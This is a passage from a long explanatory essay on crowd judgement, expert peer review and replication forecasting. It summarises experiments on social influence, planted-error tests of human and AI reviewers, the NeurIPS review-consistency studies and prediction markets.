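| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 80, 110, 155 | 115 | 1,175 | 950 | 225 |
| 92.5, 107.5, 115 | 105 | 112.5 | 87.5 | 25 |

Since the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. This is true whether or not the guesses are independent. The guarantee is weak, however. If everyone guesses 300, the average is also 300 and is no more accurate than any one guess. A single member can also be closer to the truth than the average, as happens when the guesses are 100, 110 and 120.

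Extra diversity makes a group more accurate only when individual error rises by less than the spread does, though people often misread the theorem as saying that a more diverse group is more accurate. In the second row of the table, the third person guesses 155 instead of 125. The spread nearly triples, but individual error rises by a larger amount, so the average gets worse.

In the third row, each of the original three moves halfway towards the group's average. This brings all three closer to the truth but leaves the average's error unchanged.

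### Showing people one another's guesses

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich and ran twelve sessions of twelve people. Sitting alone in cubicles, the students answered six questions five times each, such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is and how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, all twelve guesses for another two, and nothing about the others' guesses for the remaining two. They earned money for guesses within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so agreeing with the others earned them nothing in itself.

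The plain average, which had worked well for Galton's ox, did badly here even before participants saw each other's guesses. For example, Switzerland had 198 registered murders, but the mean of the first guesses was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The median was 170. Across the experiment, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess only 21% of the time. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the effect of very large ones. It beat individual guesses 77% of the time. But it was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%, so this crowd, unlike Galton's, had a consistent bias.

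When students could see other people's guesses, their own guesses became more alike, but the group's error hardly changed. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's guesses. The team scored this from 0, when the true answer lay outside all twelve guesses, to 6, when it lay between the middle two. Groups that saw others' guesses scored about one point lower than groups that did not. Meanwhile, the students became more confident.

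*Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (Farrell, 2011) reanalysed the data and found that the individual students had become more accurate. *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, 2011), written for the Zurich team, agreed and said that the theorem predicts this, because individual error has to fall if the group's error stays the same while the spread shrinks. Rauhut was concerned that an outsider who asks the group for advice would see a range of opinions and high average confidence, and conclude that the truth lies near the middle of the range when it often lies near the edge.

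This is a good reason to collect opinions before people share them with each other. The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, though. The groups lost much of the disagreement from which an outsider could have seen how uncertain they were, but they did not become less accurate.

### Who sees whom

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that the effect of seeing other people's guesses depends on whose guesses people see. They published their experiment in 2017, and *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in detail. They recruited 1,360 people online, put 1,040 of them into 26 networks of forty, and had the other 320 work alone. Participants estimated a quantity from a picture, such as the calories in a plate of food or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats.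 Everyone guessed three times. Before the second and third guesses, people in the networks saw the average guess of those they were connected to. Half of the networks were decentralised, meaning that everyone had the same number of connections. In the other half, the centralised ones, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else.

In the decentralised networks the standard deviation of the guesses fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, and individual error fell by 23%. But the groups' answers also improved, with the error of the mean falling by 10% and that of the median by 12%. People who worked alone and guessed again cut their own error by 3%, but the accuracy of their groups' mean and median did not change significantly.

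To explain the gain, the team used a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly revise their guess to a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' guesses. If everyone is equally connected and equally stubborn, the group settles on the average of its first guesses, so the average gets no more accurate. In the experiment, however, people with better first guesses changed them less, even after the team accounted for good guesses tending to be closer to the neighbours' average. For example, if the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, their average is 130. If the first person keeps their guess and the others move halfway to 130, the average drops to 125.

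This mechanism works only if the crowd starts out biased. In the earlier example, with guesses of 80, 110 and 125, the group's average of 105 is closer to the truth than the most accurate person's guess of 110, so the others would make the group less accurate by deferring to that person. This may explain why, in a later experiment on financial forecasts, individuals improved but the group's average did not. Becker suggests that the groups may have been accurate to begin with, or that the financial data may have been too noisy to reveal a small effect.

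In the centralised networks, results depended on the first guess of the person at the centre. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that guess pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Overall, accuracy did not reliably improve. An online discussion that one famous researcher dominates is more like a centralised network than a decentralised one.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

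Lorenz and colleagues and Becker's team both found that people's guesses converged and that individuals improved as a result. They differ on whether the group's own answer improves. Becker attributes the difference partly to sample size, since simulations based on the Zurich data suggest that groups of twelve were too small to show such a gain. Lorenz and colleagues did see a slight fall in the group's error, mainly when students saw the average. They attributed this to the inflated mean, which drew the students' guesses, most of them too low, up towards the truth.

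Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, that whether influence helps depends on how the first guesses are distributed. Suppose ten people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Nine guess 90 and one guesses 1,090, so the average is 190. Now suppose one person, chosen at random, gets a third of the total influence, and all ten share the rest equally. Nine times in ten, that person will have guessed 90, and the group's answer will fall to 157. One time in ten, that person will have guessed 1,090, and the answer will rise to 490. Unequal influence tends to help this group because it usually reduces the weight of the extreme guess. If the guesses had clustered evenly around 100, giving one person a third of the influence would usually have made the answer worse.

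(The example also shows why "usually better" is a slippery standard, since the tenth case is a disaster. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict can change with the way one measures error.)

They tested the idea on four published experiments, including the two above, with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. For each task they calculated whether the first guesses fitted a bell curve better or a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. Where the long-tailed curve fitted better, as it did for most tasks, groups tended to be more accurate after people had seen one another's guesses. Where the bell curve fitted better, groups were more accurate before seeing them.

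This probably accounts for part of the Zurich result. Lorenz and colleagues scored their groups by the geometric mean, which already limits the effect of wild guesses, so the students' exchanges had less error left to correct. But the reanalysis treats any exchange as making influence less equal, on the grounds that some people are always more persuasive or more stubborn than others. It is therefore better evidence about when exchange helps than about which network is best. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, published in the same month, Centola (2022) still names centralisation as the key network property.

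Neither explanation means that it is always safe to let a crowd talk. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that when a crowd is biased, people who learn one another's estimates gather more tightly around the wrong value. It proposes taking into account how much each person resists influence, because in the Zurich data the people who changed their guesses least tended to be closer to the truth.

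### Relying on a few proven judges

When some people know much more than others, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, recommend ranking judges by their record and averaging the judgements of about five of the best. This is a compromise between averaging everyone and relying on the single best judge, who is hard to identify. In simulations and in 90 existing datasets, groups of five knowledgeable judges were accurate across a wide range of conditions.

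A large crowd can include many poor judges and still be accurate, as long as their errors cancel. For example, a crowd might have fifty judges with independent errors, of whom five are good, with an error variance of 1, and forty-five are poor, with a variance of 9. If nobody leans either way, the average of all fifty has an expected squared error of 0.16, slightly better than the 0.20 of the five good judges. But if the forty-five poor judges all lean one unit too high, the crowd's expected squared error rises to 0.97, about five times that of the five good judges and hardly better than the 1.0 expected of a single good judge.

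Forecasting studies have similar results. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2015) used 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. They measured how each person performed relative to the group, kept those who contributed positively, and weighted them accordingly. This method beat both a plain average and weights based only on each person's accuracy, and it also worked on economic forecasts from the European Central Bank. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that small groups of elite forecasters beat larger groups of less accomplished ones, whether they forecast in polls or traded in markets.

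All of these methods need a scored record of past answers. A short record makes lucky people look more accurate than they are, which is one reason to average five people's answers instead of relying on the top scorer's.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to use a crowd to answer a one-off question when there is no record of who is reliable. The researchers ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

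Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but more people have heard of Philadelphia. *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019) gives the figures for a group of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Only 33% correctly answered "no", so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. But the students predicted, on average, that only 23% would answer "no". Because "no" was ten points more popular than predicted, the method picks it.

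The method works because people who think Philadelphia is the capital have no reason to expect much disagreement, while people who know it is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. If, for illustration, the 67% who said yes expected 88% of people to say yes, and the 33% who said no expected 55% to say yes, the average forecast for "yes" would be 0.67 × 88 + 0.33 × 55, or about 77%, well above the actual 67%. The informed minority would underestimate the "yes" vote, but the larger uninformed group would overestimate it by enough to pull the average up.

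Asking people how sure they are is a simpler remedy, but someone who has never heard of Harrisburg can be very sure that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In tests, the team's method made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, according to MIT News.

Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for panel decisions about scientific merit, among other things. It would suit such panels because it needs no track record and lets a well-informed minority prevail. But it relies on the minority disagreeing because it has better evidence. If 10% of a crowd believes a crank theory, the believers might expect 12% of the crowd to agree with them, while the other 90% expect 3%. The average prediction is then 3.9%, which is below the actual 10%, so the theory is surprisingly popular and the method endorses it. The method also cannot help when nobody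 in the crowd knows the answer, as with the climate paper before someone looked at its Uzbek figures.

### What carries over to scientific claims

Galton thought that the average competitor in Plymouth could judge an ox about as well as the average voter could judge a political question. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that such contests were popular in Cornwall and that the great majority of entrants were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and estimated the meat on living animals as part of their job. This is hard to check because the cards recorded names and addresses but not occupations. If Perry-Coste was right, most of the people in this famous example of amateur judgement were professionals. The Zurich students had no such experience with crime statistics and badly underestimated them.

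Galton's competitors were also, in his words, "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory". Researchers assessing a rival's theory may be neither.

The experimenters could score everyone because they knew the answers. For most new scientific claims, nobody knows the answers yet, so it is hard to find the five best judges or to tell whether a crowd is biased in one direction. Researchers have come closer to this situation by asking lay people to predict whether studies will replicate, or to rate news stories that professional fact-checkers have also rated.

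Many scientific questions have yes-or-no answers, so errors on either side of the truth cannot average out. Becker notes that on such questions confident people tend to be more accurate only if the majority is already right, and that in the usual models discussion tends to entrench whatever the majority first believed. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments on questions that have a single compelling wrong answer, though anyone could work out the right one by logic. Groups whose members could influence one another easily went wrong. People who first admitted they were unsure learned more than those who had confidently chosen the wrong answer. Readers of a persuasive paper built on bad data face much the same kind of question.

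These experiments may underestimate how well scientists can judge claims together, because most of them let people exchange only numbers, whereas scientists exchange reasons. Becker describes a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that discussed a question gave better estimates than large groups of people answering alone, and participants' accounts suggested that the arguments mattered. Other experiments have found gains from exchanging numbers alone, and nobody has established which kind of exchange works best. Still, a reader who points out that Uzbekistan's economy did not shrink by 90% in 2000 gives everyone else a reason to change their minds, while a low rating from the same reader would barely move the average.

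## How well expert reviewers catch errors

The case for opening review to everyone depends on how well a few chosen referees already catch errors. The most direct way to measure this is to insert known errors into a sound paper, send it to referees and count how many of the errors they report.

### Planted errors

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues tested how well reviewers catch errors at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They added eight errors to a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. On average, reviewers commented on two of the errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The number of errors found did not depend on whether reviewers knew who the authors were or had to sign their reports.

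In a larger trial at the same journal, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

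Two of the three groups in that trial received training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, and it made little difference. The BMJ reviewers spent about two hours on each paper with or without training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

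Detection rates varied widely between errors. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were much worse at noticing errors about the study's context.

These differences make a second reviewer less useful than the average suggests. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of noticing each of the nine errors, two independent reviewers would find 4.5 errors on average, and three would find 5.8. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of noticing each of six hard ones. One reviewer would still find 2.6 on average, but two would find only 4.0, three would find 4.9, and ten would find 7.5. Adding reviewers therefore helps much more than training them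 did, as long as the extra reviewers also spend two hours on the paper.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones authors make themselves, but reviewers have done no better with real manuscripts. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

A paper's conclusion also affects how closely reviewers check it. A 2010 experiment sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of the same trial, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and scored the identical methods higher when the result was positive. Papers with exciting results, which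 are the most likely to mislead people, therefore get less scrutiny.

### AI reviewers on the same kind of test

Recent planted-error tests have mostly used AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering or deleting sentences. The best system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, but adding a different model did, as the theory of independent errors predicts. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure taken, and no system asked whether there were others.

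The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 errors. Some of the other 441 comments may also be right, because the papers had faults before Litvak altered them, but Litvak did not check those comments. It is therefore unclear how much work an editor would have sorting them.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in thirty preprints, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They also gave the AI reviewers clean copies to measure false alarms. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. Most systems found at most 27% of them, while the team's own system, which downloads and reads the cited papers, found 47%.

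Neither test included human referees, and the 71% and the BMJ reviewers' 30% are for different errors in different fields. Still, the gap is so wide that an AI system probably finds more errors of this kind than one referee with two hours for the review. Whether journals benefit depends on how they use the system. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that if both referees read the same AI report, they may repeat its mistakes and miss the same errors it does, and that giving the report to only one of them can work better. Using many AI reviewers has the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

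### A fake paper and 304 journals

In 2013 John Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*, tested journals instead of individual referees by sending a fake paper to 304 open-access journals, which let anyone read their articles free and often charge authors to publish. By the time *Science* went to press, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). Another 20 were still considering it, and the websites of the other 29 seemed to be abandoned. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper.

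This is damning for those journals but poor evidence about referees, because a journal may have accepted the paper after a referee read it and missed its faults, or accepted it unread to collect the fee. Bohannon also conceded that the test had no control group of subscription journals, so it cannot show that open-access publishing caused the acceptances.

### Two committees, one paper

Researchers rarely know all the errors in a real paper, but they can check whether two sets of reviewers reach the same verdict. In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and the other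 committee accepted only half of those.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. Again, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 23% slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

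When the organisers asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers, 48% of the answers described a borderline case that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or close earlier work that the other had missed, even though nearly every submission had at least three reviewers. Because of flaws it considered fatal, the conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted. In an ordinary year, with one committee per paper, some of those would have been published.

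Cortes and Lawrence also used the 2014 scores to estimate how far reviewers share a standard. Like Debernardi, they split each score into a part common to everyone who read the paper, the reviewer's general generosity and the reviewer's private opinion of that paper. With generosity removed, the common part had a variance of 1.28 and the private part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variance was shared. That supports open review's premise that a common standard exists. Averaging would also help, since the variance of the private part falls to 0.42 with three independent reviewers and 0.13 with ten.

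Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree perfectly because both accept the papers with the most references. As a closer measure of correctness, they looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, scores had no detectable relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the relation was weak but detectable (0.22), and they conclude that reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. The 0.05 probably understates the reviewers' skill, because the accepted papers' scores were all fairly high and so varied less. Citations also measure popularity as much as truth. Even so, the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

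### A famous name

Reviewers can also agree for a bad reason, such as an author's reputation. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited 3,299 people to review it, and 534 sent reports. The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author. Each then received the same manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

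| Author shown | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

The author's name also affected how reviewers answered questions they should have judged from the manuscript alone. Compared with reviewers who saw no name, those who saw Smith's were more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, and those who saw Inoua's were less likely to agree.

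A Nobel laureate's record is real evidence about a paper, but the editor already knows the record, and three referees who all rely on it give the editor the same information three times. The experiment covers a single paper of unknown quality, so it cannot show which of the three sets of verdicts was most accurate, but it does show that the verdicts depended heavily on information from outside the manuscript. In Godlee's trial, too, reviewers who did not know who had written the paper were less likely to recommend rejection (a result at the edge of statistical significance), although they found as many errors as the others.

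This bias is a reason to hide authors' names, which is hard to do in open review of preprints. Names also affect who agrees to review. Of the researchers who answered the invitation, 39% agreed when it named Smith and 29% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew Inoua's name when they agreed were less harsh than those who learned it later, which offset part of the bias.

### Reviews of papers that journals later retracted

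Another approach is to examine reviews of papers that were later retracted. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of peer review in identifying issues leading to retractions*, matched Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers with Publons, a site where reviewers can record their reports. They excluded retractions that referees could not have prevented, such as those caused by publishers' mistakes, which left 260 first-round reviews of 160 papers. Two people read each review and recorded what it recommended and whether it raised the problem that later led to the retraction. A third settled their disagreements.

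Of the 260 reviews, 21 (8%) recommended rejection, 111 asked for major revisions, 73 asked for minor ones, and 55 recommended acceptance without changes. About half of the reviewers therefore saw little or nothing wrong. Only 68 reviews (26%) mentioned a problem connected with the eventual retraction, and about 10% praised the part of the paper that later proved faulty.

Reviewers flagged 36% of problems with results, 34% of problems with data and 31% of problems with methods or analysis, but only 11% of plagiarism. The low rate for plagiarism is unsurprising, since a reviewer can spot copied text only by remembering the original. Software that compares documents detects copying much better.

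Reviewers with more expertise were more likely to catch the problem. The team measured how closely each review resembled the same person's other reviews, as a sign of whether the paper lay within the reviewer's usual subject. Each ten-point rise in similarity roughly doubled the odds of catching the problem, which would raise a 26% chance to about 44%. Similarity made a clear difference for every type of problem except plagiarism. Reviewers who caught the problem also had more experience, with an average of 6.1 years between their first and latest recorded reviews, compared with 4.4 for those who missed it.

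One of the main arguments for open review, made by Arvan and colleagues, is that no clear evidence shows chosen referees to be better than volunteers. Zheng and colleagues did not study volunteers, but their result suggests that editors gain something by picking well-matched referees. A supporter of open review could answer that volunteers are also well matched, since people mostly comment on subjects they know. That may be true of a preprint's first few readers but less true once it becomes famous.

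The 26% figure is a poor measure of how often referees catch bad papers in general, because the sample included only papers that had passed review. Suppose a hundred manuscripts each have a fatal fault, two referees review each one, and each referee independently has a 60% chance of noticing the fault. If editors reject a paper whenever either referee notices, they will on average reject 84 and publish 16. The reviews of those 16 would not mention the fault, so someone who read only those reviews might conclude that the referees were useless.

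Real editors don't follow so strict a rule. Thirteen of the 160 papers appeared even though every review in the sample recommended rejection. Some authors may have revised enough to satisfy the editor. Some editors may also have had more favorable reports that are missing from the sample, since reviewers choose whether to post to Publons and 102 of the papers had only one review there. But in at least some cases a referee raised the problem and the journal still published the paper, which adding reviewers would not fix.

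The coding was also lenient. Some retraction notices said only that the results were unreliable, and the team then counted any doubt about the results as a catch. (They excluded retractions over faked reviews, missing ethical approval and disputed authorship.)

### Why fraud gets past referees

Experimenters who plant errors put them where a careful reader of the manuscript could find them, so their studies show little about how well referees catch competent fraud. Someone who invents a dataset can make the methods, tables and conclusions as consistent as those in an honest paper, leaving the referee nothing to notice. Zheng's sample also provides little evidence about detecting fraud, since Retraction Watch listed fabricated or falsified data as a reason for only three of the 160 retractions, though it recorded vaguer concerns about data for many more.

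Careless fraud does leave traces that reviewers can notice. One reviewer in Zheng's sample remarked that "some bands in different blots look very similar", referring to images of laboratory gels, and the journal later retracted the paper for image manipulation. *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal* points out that a statistician may notice unusual data or results that look too perfect. In an honest trial, chance makes the treatment and control groups differ slightly in age, weight and blood pressure. If twenty such comparisons all show almost no difference, someone may have made up the numbers.

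A referee who has the raw data can check much more. Inventing believable records for 300 patients is harder than inventing a believable average, because the records must reproduce the relation between age, weight and blood pressure, along with the missing entries and rounding habits of real clinics. Referees often lack the raw data, and adding more readers of the manuscript would not make up for that.

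### The case for journal review

A referee who reports three errors out of nine still gives the authors a chance to fix those three before anyone relies on the paper. Review also sorts papers by quality, though roughly. At the BMJ, reviewers who recommended rejection had found more of the errors than those who did not, so their recommendations were related to the papers' faults. The NeurIPS committees were inconsistent about good papers, but when one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 15% when the first had rejected it.

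Zheng and colleagues cite work endorsing review as a filter, including a finding that preprints about COVID-19 had a higher retraction rate than journal papers on the same subject. But withdrawing a preprint is probably easier for an author than retracting an article. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 were published elsewhere, many of them in other leading venues. Rejection by one selective venue therefore often only changes where a paper appears, which helps readers who pay attention to the venue more than those who don't.

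Whether review improves papers is harder to establish, because the experiments mostly count errors or compare verdicts. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Siler and others, which found that review rarely changes the core of a manuscript and mostly affects narrower technical details. Such details can matter, as the wrong exchange rate in the climate paper did. In Zheng's own sample, 11% of reviews suggested a way to fix the problem that later led to the paper's retraction.

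The strongest point in favour of expert review may be that somebody reads the paper. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021, and 99.7% of them had at least three reviews when the conference released the first reviews to authors. This took more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers, and hundreds of organisers to follow up with them.

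## Forecasting which findings will replicate

Journals rarely ask referees how likely a finding is to recur when someone repeats the study. Since 2012, several teams have asked groups of people, mostly researchers, this question and compared their answers with the results of replications. Because the replications show which forecasts were right, these studies are the best-measured test of pooled judgement on scientific claims.

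The replications come from large projects that repeat published studies, mostly in psychology and economics, with new participants and usually bigger samples. The project teams usually count a replication as a success if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original study and the effect is statistically significant, which by convention means a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect.)

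### One trade in a replication market

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran the first replication markets and argued that such markets could show quickly and cheaply which findings would hold up. The organisers give each trader tokens to buy and sell contracts that pay one token if a particular finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. The organisers later exchange the tokens for money.

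Traders in the early projects dealt with a computer program, which raised the price when someone bought and lowered it when someone sold. Under its formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, moving the price from *p* up to *q* means buying

*b* × [ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))] contracts

for *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) tokens. The organisers choose *b*, and the larger it is, the more tokens it takes to move the price.

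Suppose *b* is 10, the price is 0.50, and a trader who has read the paper thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating. Pushing the price to 0.60 means buying 4.05 contracts for 2.23 tokens. If the finding replicates, the trader gains 1.82 tokens, and if it doesn't, the trader loses 2.23. The trader therefore expects to gain 0.7 × 1.82 − 0.3 × 2.23, or about 0.6 tokens. Pushing the price on to 0.70 adds another 0.2. Beyond that, each contract costs more than the trader thinks it is worth, so the trader stops. Someone who thinks the chance is only 40% would then sell and push the price back down.

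The market's final price serves as its forecast. The forecast is imperfect, partly because traders who run out of tokens can't push the price all the way to their own estimate. But unlike a survey that asks everyone about every finding, a market lets traders put their tokens on the findings they know most about.

### Discussion instead of trading

The repliCATS project, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, uses group discussion instead of trading. It follows the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each member of a group reads the paper and privately gives lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the claim will replicate, along with reasons. Members then see and discuss one another's estimates and reasons. Each privately makes a second estimate, and a formula combines the second estimates into one forecast.

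For example, four people might start at 80%, 70%, 65% and 25%, which average 60%. The fourth explains that the original study had only thirty people in each group and barely reached significance. The others come down to 60%, 50% and 45%, the fourth moves up to 30%, and the group's forecast falls to 46%.

In a market, the fourth person could only have sold contracts, and the others would have seen the price drop without learning why. The IDEA protocol lets people share their reasons, while the private first round keeps some of the independence that makes averaging work. But the protocol doesn't pay people to be right, and a plain average gives careless and careful members equal weight. The project has tried many other formulas, and its public dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes forecasts from 38 of them.

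### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the share of findings for which the forecast falls on the right side of 50%. This treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast, so researchers also use the Brier score. They count a successful replication as 1 and a failed one as 0, square the difference between each forecast and its outcome, and average the squares over all the findings. A lower Brier score means the forecasts were more accurate.

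If a forecaster gives three findings chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first replicates, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.16. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, since 0.5² is 0.25. A forecaster can easily do worse. For example, someone who says 0.9 every time when half of the findings replicate scores 0.41.

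A Brier score slightly below 0.25 doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which findings are more likely to replicate. If 37.5% of a set of findings replicate, a forecaster who knows that base rate and gives every finding a 37.5% chance scores 0.234. Forecasters need to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the findings they call 70% likely replicate, and they also need to give higher chances to the findings that replicate than to those that don't.

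### The first 103 findings

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the forecasts from four replication projects. Participants first estimated each finding's chance of replicating in a survey, then traded on it in a prediction market. The table also shows how often someone would have been right by always predicting whichever outcome turned out to be more common in each project.

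| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right | Same answer every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology papers from 2008 | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Laboratory experiments in economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2, older and newer psychology | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
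| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The markets correctly predicted seven more of the 103 findings than the surveys did, a difference that could be due to chance. The markets' advantage was clearer when Gordon and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, because market prices were further from 50% than survey averages. In the economics project, neither the markets nor the surveys did better than predicting that every finding would replicate.

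Forecasters were too optimistic. The average market price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated, so pessimistic forecasts were much more reliable than optimistic ones. Of the 31 findings forecast to fail, 28 did, but only 47 of the 72 forecast to replicate did so. Some of the failures may have been the replicators' fault, since the samples in two of the projects were too small to detect a real effect that the original study had exaggerated.

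The accuracy of prediction markets also varies from round to round. The first 41 psychology forecasts came from two rounds, and Schimmack, in *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021), found that the markets were right on 20 of 22 findings in one round and 10 of 19 in the other. Across both rounds, they did not do significantly better than predicting that every study would fail to replicate.

Averaging the forecasts of only some survey participants may predict replication better than either markets or full surveys. In a conference poster, Gordon (2019) averaged only the quarter of participants whose estimates varied most from one finding to another. These averages were right 76% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.181, compared with 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the full surveys (lower is better). Choosing people this way requires no record of past accuracy, which judges of new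 scientific claims seldom have. But the method was tested on the same 103 findings that had suggested it, so it needs testing on others.

Forecasts were less accurate in a more recent project. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on well-known studies in social psychology and decision making that students at the University of Hong Kong were repeating. The markets and the surveys each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly (64%). Sixteen studies replicated, so predicting that all 28 would replicate would have been right 57% of the time. Traders were again too optimistic, predicting that 70% would replicate.

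### Forecasters without expertise

Hoogeveen and colleagues, in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology about 27 prominent findings. People who read a short plain description of each study were right 59% of the time. Another group also saw the strength of the original evidence, given as a number with a verbal explanation, and was right 67% of the time. The expert surveys were right 66% of the time, though on a different set of findings. Much of the gap between laypeople and experts seems to come from not having the statistics or the training to read them.

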